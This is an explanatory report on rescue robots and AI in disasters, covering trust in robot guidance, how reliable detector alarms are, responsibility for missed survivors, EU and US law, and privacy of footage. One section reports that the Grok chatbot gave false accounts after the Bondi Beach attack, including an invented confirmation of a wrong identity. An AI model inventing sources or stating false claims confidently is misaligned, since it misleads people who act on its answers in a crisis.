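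There is also evidence that people trust robots too little. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 55% of participants were less forgiving of mistakes made by robots than of those made by people or search engines. But 84% reported more trust when a robot admitted its errors.

Even an honest admission of error can restore trust in a robot whose guidance has not improved. Wagner's slides describe virtual evacuations in which a robot that had taken a roundabout route apologised, promised to do better or gave a reason to follow it. In one comparison, 23% of people trusted the robot when it gave its message early, and 70% when it waited until they had to choose an exit. A robot with a known fault should tell people not to follow it, and should promise better guidance only after someone has fixed the fault and tested the repair.

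### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose a drone checks 1,000 places, and one in fifty holds a survivor. Its detector has the same error rates as the one in the earlier search example, with alarms for 90% of the survivors and 5% of the empty places:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Nobody there | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are right. The detector rarely raises a false alarm at any one empty place, but there are so many empty places that false alarms outnumber real finds.

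About one crew in five would find nobody at the first five alarms and could easily conclude that the detector is useless. If the crew then ignored every second alarm, it would miss about half of the survivors the detector found.

But 27% is more than 13 times the starting chance of 2%. If each place takes 20 minutes to check, one crew working round the clock can check 144 places in 48 hours. If it chose them at random, it would find about three people. By following the alarms, it would finish all 67 checks in just over 22 hours and find 18 people, assuming every check finds anyone who is there.

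A commander who trusted the machine too much might mark all 933 places without an alarm as empty, and would then abandon the two survivors in them. Rescuers should search those places last rather than skip them.

Crews could trust the same detector more in a building where families had reported people missing. If one place in five held a survivor, 82% of its alarms would be right. So a crew needs to know both the detector's error rates and how likely a survivor was in that area before the alarm.

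### What helps a crew judge a report

A photograph lets someone reject an obvious false alarm without walking to it. Suppose a viewer rejects 80% of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of the real finds. The crew then has about 27 places to visit instead of 67, which saves about 13 hours, and nearly two-thirds of those 27 places hold a survivor. In the Brisbane robot searches, operators who only had to confirm finds took about 1 minute 40 seconds to view and report each one. At that pace, viewing all 67 pictures would take under two hours.

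The viewer would also reject about one real survivor, so the crew should visit the rejected places last instead of deleting them. A second, rested viewer would help, since tired people missed remains on the robots' video in 2001. A picture doesn't help much if the person is under a slab and the alarm came from a microphone.

If a different sensor with the same error rates checks all 67 alarms, it will confirm about 16 of the real ones and two or three of the false ones. A confirmed alarm is right 87% of the time. Each unconfirmed alarm still has a 3.7% chance of being right, nearly twice the chance at an unchecked place, so the crew should not discard them.

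Confirming an alarm with a second sensor works only if the two sensors make different mistakes. A warm pipe, for example, might fool two heat cameras. If the second sensor confirmed half of the false alarms, only 40% of confirmed alarms would be correct.

A map label such as "possible survivor, about one in four" is more useful than a red pin because the crew knows to expect several empty visits, so a run of them doesn't look like a fault. The stated probability has to match how often such alarms turn out to be real. If only six in ten of the alarms marked 90% are real, the display encourages crews to trust it too much.

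Dimša and colleagues built simulated robots that start by treating every unseen place as free of obstacles, fire and victims. On a simple map, an unsearched place would look the same as one where a robot had looked and found nobody. The system therefore keeps two more layers, one for whether a robot has ever observed a place and one for confidence in the information.

Each new look moves the confidence value part of the way towards 1. If a look closes 60% of the gap, confidence goes from 0 to 0.6 after one look and to 0.84 after two. It then falls steadily until a robot looks again. A commander could use this to see that a stairwell was clear an hour ago but has not been checked since. The value is a rule of thumb, not a probability. Two looks through the same dust would raise it even if both missed the same person.

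The rates in the picture and sensor examples are assumptions, and Dimša and colleagues tested their map on simulated robots, not on crews. The evacuation researchers have measured only whether a message makes people follow a robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot whose directions differed from the crowd's movement, which helps only when the robot is right. A better test would give crews a mixture of correct and incorrect reports and count the survivors they reached and the empty places they visited, with and without each aid.

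### When a robot speaks to survivors

Wagner wants an evacuation robot to be authoritative, attract attention and keep conversations short, because people may otherwise stop to stare at it or ask questions. The robot should also use gestures, lights and signs, since English-only directions would put some people at a disadvantage. In Wagner's tests, people best understood a robot with two arms and a changing display.

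People follow bad directions as well as good ones when they come from an authority. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, people heard public address announcements instructing them to return to their desks. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment*, Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested human wardens in a virtual metro fire with 131 participants. Instructions influenced which exit people chose, and the effect could vary with the warden's apparent authority. People may therefore give a robot in fire service colours more authority than its sensors justify. The robot should give firm orders only when it has recent information about the route, and otherwise say that it doesn't know whether the exit is clear.

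The robot also has to notice whether anyone is following, because more trust would not help a person who misses its signals. In one of Dimša and colleagues' simulations, a robot that switched between approaching people and leading them got more people out than one that led continuously, but the researchers detected no increase in trust or reduction in deaths. Mendoza and colleagues found that simulated evacuees spent much longer in danger if they panicked or failed to notice the drone.

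All of these experiments concern people who can move. Someone trapped under rubble can't choose an exit, but what a robot tells them may lead them to use up their strength, try to pull free or stop calling for help. The safest design relays a rescuer's live voice. If the link is too weak, the robot could play short recorded messages that rescuers and medics have approved in advance.

The robot should first tell the survivor that it is a robot and whether a rescuer can hear them. It can then ask questions the survivor can answer by knocking, such as whether anyone else is nearby. It should not promise a rescue time, because the plan may change. Before going back to report its find, it should say that it is leaving to get help, or the survivor may think rescuers have given up.

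Wagner suggests that robots could patrol corridors during a shooting and broadcast warnings to shelter in place. A general warning may help, but if a robot asks people to call out, their replies could reveal where they are hiding. Police should decide when a robot may ask for a reply.

### Chatbots after the Bondi Beach attack

Many people outside the site will get their information from general chatbots, which may have no direct link to the police or rescuers. On December 14, 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrested a gun from one of them. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then gave several false accounts:

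| Grok's answer | What reporters found |
|---|---|
| "Edward Crabtree" had disarmed the gunman | It was Ahmed al Ahmed |
| A man's family and two news outlets had confirmed another wrong identity for the bystander | It was Ahmed al Ahmed |
| A victim had staged his injuries | The claim was false |
| A video of the attack showed a cyclone at another beach | It showed the attack |

The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports the misidentification and the claim about the victim. The Star's article of the same title (2025) carries the same story from the news agency AFP, so the two papers count as one source. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* is the source for the invented confirmation and the cyclone.

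The Australian news agency AAP traced the Crabtree name to a website set up on the day of the attack (Atkinson, 2025, *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*). According to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, most of the site's other links led nowhere. When the magazine later asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok gave the right name and explained where the false one came from, though by then it may also have been drawing on reporters' work. Other answers still occasionally repeated the false name. Checking the website's age before answering might have prevented the error.

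These reports don't measure how often Grok was wrong, but they show that a confident answer with named sources can be false. A command post that used a chatbot to summarise social media could receive the same false claims, so its staff should open the original sources before acting on a summary.

Reliable sources can also disagree early on. On December 15, Atkinson reported at least 15 people killed, while another AAP article, *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* (Silk, 2025), reported at least 16. One count may have included a gunman. A chatbot should give both figures with their times and sources.

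A cautious answer on the first evening, before reporters had confirmed the bystander's name, might have been: "Police have confirmed an attack at Bondi Beach. Reports of the number of dead differ. I can't confirm who disarmed the gunman. If you are nearby, follow police instructions, and call 000 if you are in danger." The system should add the time of its latest information and a link to police updates.

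Someone near the beach may urgently need official safety advice, so the system should pass it on at once rather than refuse every question about the attack. It should withhold names and accusations until police or established reporters have independently confirmed them. Ten websites that copy one article provide no more confirmation than one, just as two cameras can mistake the same pipe for a person. The system should also treat a video as unverified until someone has established where and when it was filmed.

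Once reporters had confirmed Ahmed al Ahmed's name, a machine that still withheld it would have helped the false name spread. The company should also send a correction to everyone who received the false name, since few of them will ask again.

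## Who answers for a machine's mistakes, and what may it record?

If a machine marks a house as empty and someone later dies there, the agency that sent the machine owes the family an explanation, even if nobody was careless. The agency can give one only if the machine kept good records. But the cameras that make those records also film injured people who never agreed to it, and sometimes the dead. Before it sends a machine out, the agency therefore needs rules on who answers for mistakes and what its machines may record.

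### What researchers and rescuers worry about

Researchers have written little about the ethics of rescue robots. Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021), in *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics*, searched five databases for peer-reviewed papers in English that mentioned ethics and either "rescue robot" or "disaster robot". Only six of the 429 results discussed the subject in any depth. The review sorted their concerns into seven themes:

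| Theme | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 4 | A drone mostly finds people who live near its base |
| Privacy | 3 | A robot's route gives away who lives in an area |
| Responsibility | 3 | It is unclear whether the operator, programmer or maker is to blame |
| Safety | 3 | A robot hits someone it failed to recognise |
| Replacement of workers | 2 | Robots take over the most dangerous jobs |
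| False or excessive expectations | 1 | A crew uses a robot for a job it can't do |
| Trust | 1 | Rescuers can't predict what a robot will do |

Most of the six papers used simulations or imagined scenarios, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. The search terms partly explain why there were so few papers. Wang, Christen and Hunt (2021), in *Ethical Considerations Associated with "Humanitarian Drones"*, searched for words such as "drone" and "humanitarian", included reports from aid organisations, and found 47 relevant texts.

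One of the six papers draws on rescuers' own views. Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, held workshops for a European research project. There were three, with 23 firefighters in all, and they brought out several conflicts:

- A robot keeps rescuers out of danger, but it may notice less than they would and make it harder for medics to assess or advise a casualty.
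- Extra information helps the search, but it can expose victims' injuries and rescuers' stress levels.
- A robot may reach a trapped person first, but meeting a machine with no human nearby could be terrifying.
- A robot that works without supervision makes it harder to say who is responsible for its mistakes.

On privacy, Harbers and colleagues concluded that the benefits of collecting information in a rescue largely outweigh the harms, provided that only professional rescue organisations see the information and that they use it only for rescue.

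In a much larger review of personal data in humanitarian crises, *Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence*, Kreutzer, Orbinski and colleagues (2025) screened 11,419 records and kept 218 studies, 66 of which discussed AI. The most common concern, raised in 134 studies, was that private data might reach third parties. Lack of informed consent came up in 91 studies, lack of accountability in 52, and the use of data for undisclosed purposes in 40. Only 16 mentioned that people may be unable to correct wrong information about themselves or get compensation.

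These counts reflect what academics write about, which may differ from what hurts people most. Only four of the studies had an author from a low-income country, and seven had one from a humanitarian organisation. Search and rescue was a purpose of the data in only 11 studies.

### Rescuers expect to take the blame

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station to imagine a crash involving an ambulance that drives itself. The crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. Even so, most respondents held the crew mainly responsible:

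| Mainly responsible | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its maker | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

The 18 people who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the total responsibility. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Here, emergency workers put their own profession in that position. They may have assumed that the crew could still step in, and 34 people from one station can't represent a whole profession. One respondent would not switch the system on if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happen while it is in control.

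Dutch fire service staff feared blame whether they followed a machine or ignored it. For *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx (2024) held ten focus groups with 40 employees. Some discussed planned software that would find people in drone video, and feared a public outcry if the software showed something and they did nothing. Others discussed software that would advise on how many vehicles to send. One participant said that if they sent fewer vehicles and the fire turned out to be serious, "then it's my fault".

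Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx's *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (2024) describes a smaller set of focus groups with 11 staff, in which participants also said legal responsibility was unclear. Nine of the 25 emergency medical clinicians in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) raised the same problem.

An agency can reduce staff's fear of blame by writing down in advance that it will judge their decisions by what they knew at the time, whether they followed the machine or overruled it. Otherwise staff will choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which may not be what helps the casualty.

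### A death in a house marked clear

Suppose a drone surveys a damaged street after an earthquake, and its software marks one house green for "clear". The commander sends the only free crew elsewhere. Three days later, another crew finds a woman dead in the basement. A doctor estimates that she lived for about 30 hours after the earthquake.

Her death doesn't prove that anyone was at fault. A detector that finds nine people in ten will miss the tenth even when it works exactly as its maker promised. An investigation should look at what each party owed her:

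| Party | What it owed | Evidence that it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Honest miss rates, including for people under cover, and labels that match what the sensor can detect | Its tests included nobody indoors, but the map says "clear" |
| Operator | Usable pictures, and a warning about any gaps | The pictures are blurred, or one side of the house is missing |
| Commander | A decision based on what the label could really show, and a later check of low-priority places | A crew was free on day two and nobody sent it |
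| Agency | Tests before purchase, training, and a rule on who may declare a place clear | It never tried the software on a collapsed house |

The maker's label is probably the worst mistake in this example. A drone above a roof can't show that a basement is empty, so the map label should have read something like "nobody seen from the air at 2:10 p.m.". The agency shares the blame for that label, since one trial with a volunteer in a basement would have exposed the problem.

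The operator's part in a machine's mistakes is easy to overlook. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) describes how gaps in the way drone teams collect pictures make it harder for software to search those pictures. The teams may not know during the flight that software will be used later, so an agency that plans to use it has to tell its pilots.

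Good logs would record the pictures with their times and positions, the software version, any sensor faults, what the map showed at each moment, who saw it, and what orders followed. Suppose the software gave a shape in the basement window a score of 0.45, and the alarm was set to sound at 0.5. Investigators would want to know who chose that threshold and whether that person weighed the extra misses against the false alarms it prevented. The agency should keep its own copy of the logs, because the maker has a stake in what they show.

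Even an obvious error may not have caused the death. If crews working without the drone would have reached the house after 40 hours, the green mark made no difference to her survival. If they would have reached it after ten, the mark probably led to her death, since they would have had about 20 hours to free her. Investigators therefore also need the search plan the commander would have followed without the drone. Logs don't record what the commander thought "clear" meant, so investigators have to ask the commander.

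### Do machines leave a gap in responsibility?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally blame people for things they could foresee and control. But nobody writes the rules that a learning program follows, so its maker may be unable to predict a particular mistake and its operator may be unable to prevent it. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Nobody, then, can fairly take the blame for some serious harms.

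Much of the debate since then has been about weapons. Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that a military chain of command already divides responsibility among the people who decide when and how a weapon may act. His argument suits disaster response quite well. As with a search dog, an incident commander can't know which person a drone will miss, but knows that drones miss people and is responsible for how much the search relies on them.

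The reply fails if the commander doesn't know how often the machine errs. A commander who never learned that the software can't see into basements had authority over the search without the knowledge to use it well. Calling that person responsible would create another moral crumple zone. The maker is also outside the chain of command, so the agency has to require test results and access to logs in the purchase contract.

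*The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021), which assessed the legged robot used by the CERBERUS team, notes that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps. They concern who deserves blame, whether people can explain their own decisions, whether officials can answer to the public, and whether anyone feels a duty to prevent harm.

Good logs and a named commander would make it much easier to explain a machine's mistakes and hold someone publicly accountable for them, and testing before purchase would help prevent them. There may still be no one to blame for a missed survivor if the detector performed as promised, the pilot flew well and the commander searched in a sensible order. That is tolerable, because the same thing happens when a competent dog team misses someone. The agency should still answer to the family, and compensation should not depend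 on finding someone at fault.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", with legal obligations of their own. Battistuzzi and colleagues report that other scholars opposed the idea because such persons would be hard to hold accountable. A robot with legal duties but no money could not compensate the woman's family, and its status could shield the company that built it from liability.

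### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists among these software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medics, or sets dispatch priorities, as well as systems for emergency patient triage. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. Agencies that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to step in.

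Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 delayed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

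Ground robots may fall under different rules. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the AI Act no longer applies directly to products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead add safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules.

Annex III may not cover the software in the example, which marked houses on a map but didn't dispatch crews. However, a commander who sends crews to the marked houses is using the software to set priorities, so an agency would be wise to assume that Annex III applies.

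Families in Europe should soon find it easier to sue a manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. Member states have to put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so much of the equipment now in fire stations will stay under the old rules.

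In the United States, much of the relevant law concerns flying and negligence. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight. One person can't fly several drones at once without a waiver, which makes it harder to use a fleet. These rules still apply in a disaster, but responders can request rapid approval through a process for flights of "special governmental interest". The agency also often closes the airspace over a disaster, so volunteers can't fly there without permission. These flight rules don't determine who is responsible for a wrong label on a map when the flight itself was safe.

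Suing an American agency over a late search is difficult. In Johnson v. Department of the Interior (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a climber's death in Grand Teton National Park. It held that the law protects federal agencies from claims over judgements like the rangers' decisions about when and how to start a rescue. Rules for state and local agencies vary.

The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers from liability for ordinary carelessness but not for gross negligence. It also doesn't protect them from liability for harm they cause while operating an aircraft if the state requires a licence or insurance for it, so volunteer drone pilots should check whose insurance covers them.

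Legal protection makes sense for a commander who has two minutes to choose between buildings, but it is harder to justify for an agency that spent a year selecting its software and never tested it.

### Filming people who cannot agree to it

A robot shouldn't wait for consent from someone trapped under rubble who can't give it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows responders to use personal data, including health data, when this is necessary to protect the life of someone who can't consent. That covers finding and treating the person, but not showing the footage at a trade fair.

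Using the footage to train better software is the hard case. Developers have good reason to want it because their programs have learned mostly from actors and undamaged objects. But the survivors are in no position to bargain, and the maker profits. The agency should therefore control the footage and ask survivors for permission once they have recovered. They must lose nothing by refusing. In 35 of the studies they reviewed, Kreutzer and colleagues found concern that people who withheld data could lose aid or protection.

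Everyone else in view also has an interest in knowing about the cameras. In *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024), robotics PhD students considered a set of rescue scenarios. Almost all of them saw that privacy was an issue, but only one thought that the local community and the public should know that drones were in use. The agency could tell people through a notice on its website and a sign at the cordon, which would cost very little.

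The machines also record rescuers, and the Dutch staff in the smaller study worried that an employer could use the data to show that someone had performed badly, without the context that explained why they had departed from protocol. They suggested personal data safes, which would open only in situations the firefighter had chosen, such as a threat to their life. The safes are a good solution for heart rates and stress levels, but not for orders and map displays, which an investigation into a death needs whether or not the people involved agree to release them.

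### Images of the dead

Privacy law protects the dead unevenly. The GDPR doesn't apply to them, although EU countries may pass their own rules. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protects a person's records for 50 years after death, but it binds healthcare providers and insurers, so it may not apply to a fire department's search drone.

Photographs of the dead can harm their families. After the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight other people, Los Angeles County deputies and firefighters took and shared photographs of the bodies. In 2022 a jury awarded $31 million to Vanessa Bryant and another bereaved relative. A search drone takes thousands of pictures without anyone choosing to take each one, and it may send them to every screen in the command post.

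An agency should therefore keep close-up pictures of bodies off the shared map and show only a marker that opens the picture for the few people who need to identify or recover someone. This also protects staff. Participants in the larger Dutch study warned that video could expose dispatchers to sights they would never otherwise see in that job, and might lead to more post-traumatic stress. Relatives should hear of a death before any picture leaves the agency, and should be able to choose whether to see the picture.

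### When police want the footage

Footage of a bombed building may help police find the bomber, so a rule that kept it from them would be hard to defend. Sharing too little data can also hurt the rescue. Battistuzzi and colleagues cite research on the 2005 London attacks which found that agencies misread the UK's Data Protection Act and failed to share data, leading to mistakes in the response.

A drone that searches for survivors through broken walls will also film drugs, unlicensed workshops and people without residence papers. If residents expect the police to search the footage for these things, some will hide from the drone, and the agency would then fail to find some of the people it was looking for. This is the best argument for the limits Harbers and colleagues proposed.

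In Michigan v. Tyler (1978), the US Supreme Court held that firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and seize evidence of arson that is in plain view, and that officials may stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. Once the emergency is over, later visits need a warrant or consent. The same reasoning fits a camera that records every room and lets someone "visit" again months later, though the court was not considering such a device. Police should see whatever bears on an immediate danger or on the attack itself, and should need a court order to search the footage for anything else.

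The agency has to settle this before the disaster, because control of a site can pass to the police, as it did at Surfside, and the police may then get the footage too.

### How long to keep it

Deleting all of a machine's recordings when the search ends would protect privacy, but it could also leave people missing. In the Italian Alps, software detected a red helmet in drone pictures and led rescuers to a mountaineer's body after months of unsuccessful searching, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* (2026). At the World Trade Center, firefighters found two more sets of remains on a robot's tape that the task force had already finished with.

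Keeping everything is no better. Kreutzer and colleagues found 28 studies which complained that organisations collect more data than they need, and every extra file is one more that someone can leak. It makes sense to tie each deletion to an event:

| Record | Delete it when |
|---|---|
| Pictures of places where nobody is missing | The search and any damage survey are over |
| Pictures of places where a missing person may be | Someone finds the person, or the family agrees to stop looking |
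| Identifiable pictures of survivors | Treatment and any legal claims are over, unless the survivor agrees to more |
| Pictures of the dead | Identification and any inquest are over, after asking the relatives |
| Rescuers' heart rates and stress levels | The shift is over, unless the rescuer was hurt |
| Machine logs, map displays and orders | Any inquiry or lawsuit is over |

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short after a disaster with many deaths. The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing was still examining the emergency response in 2021.
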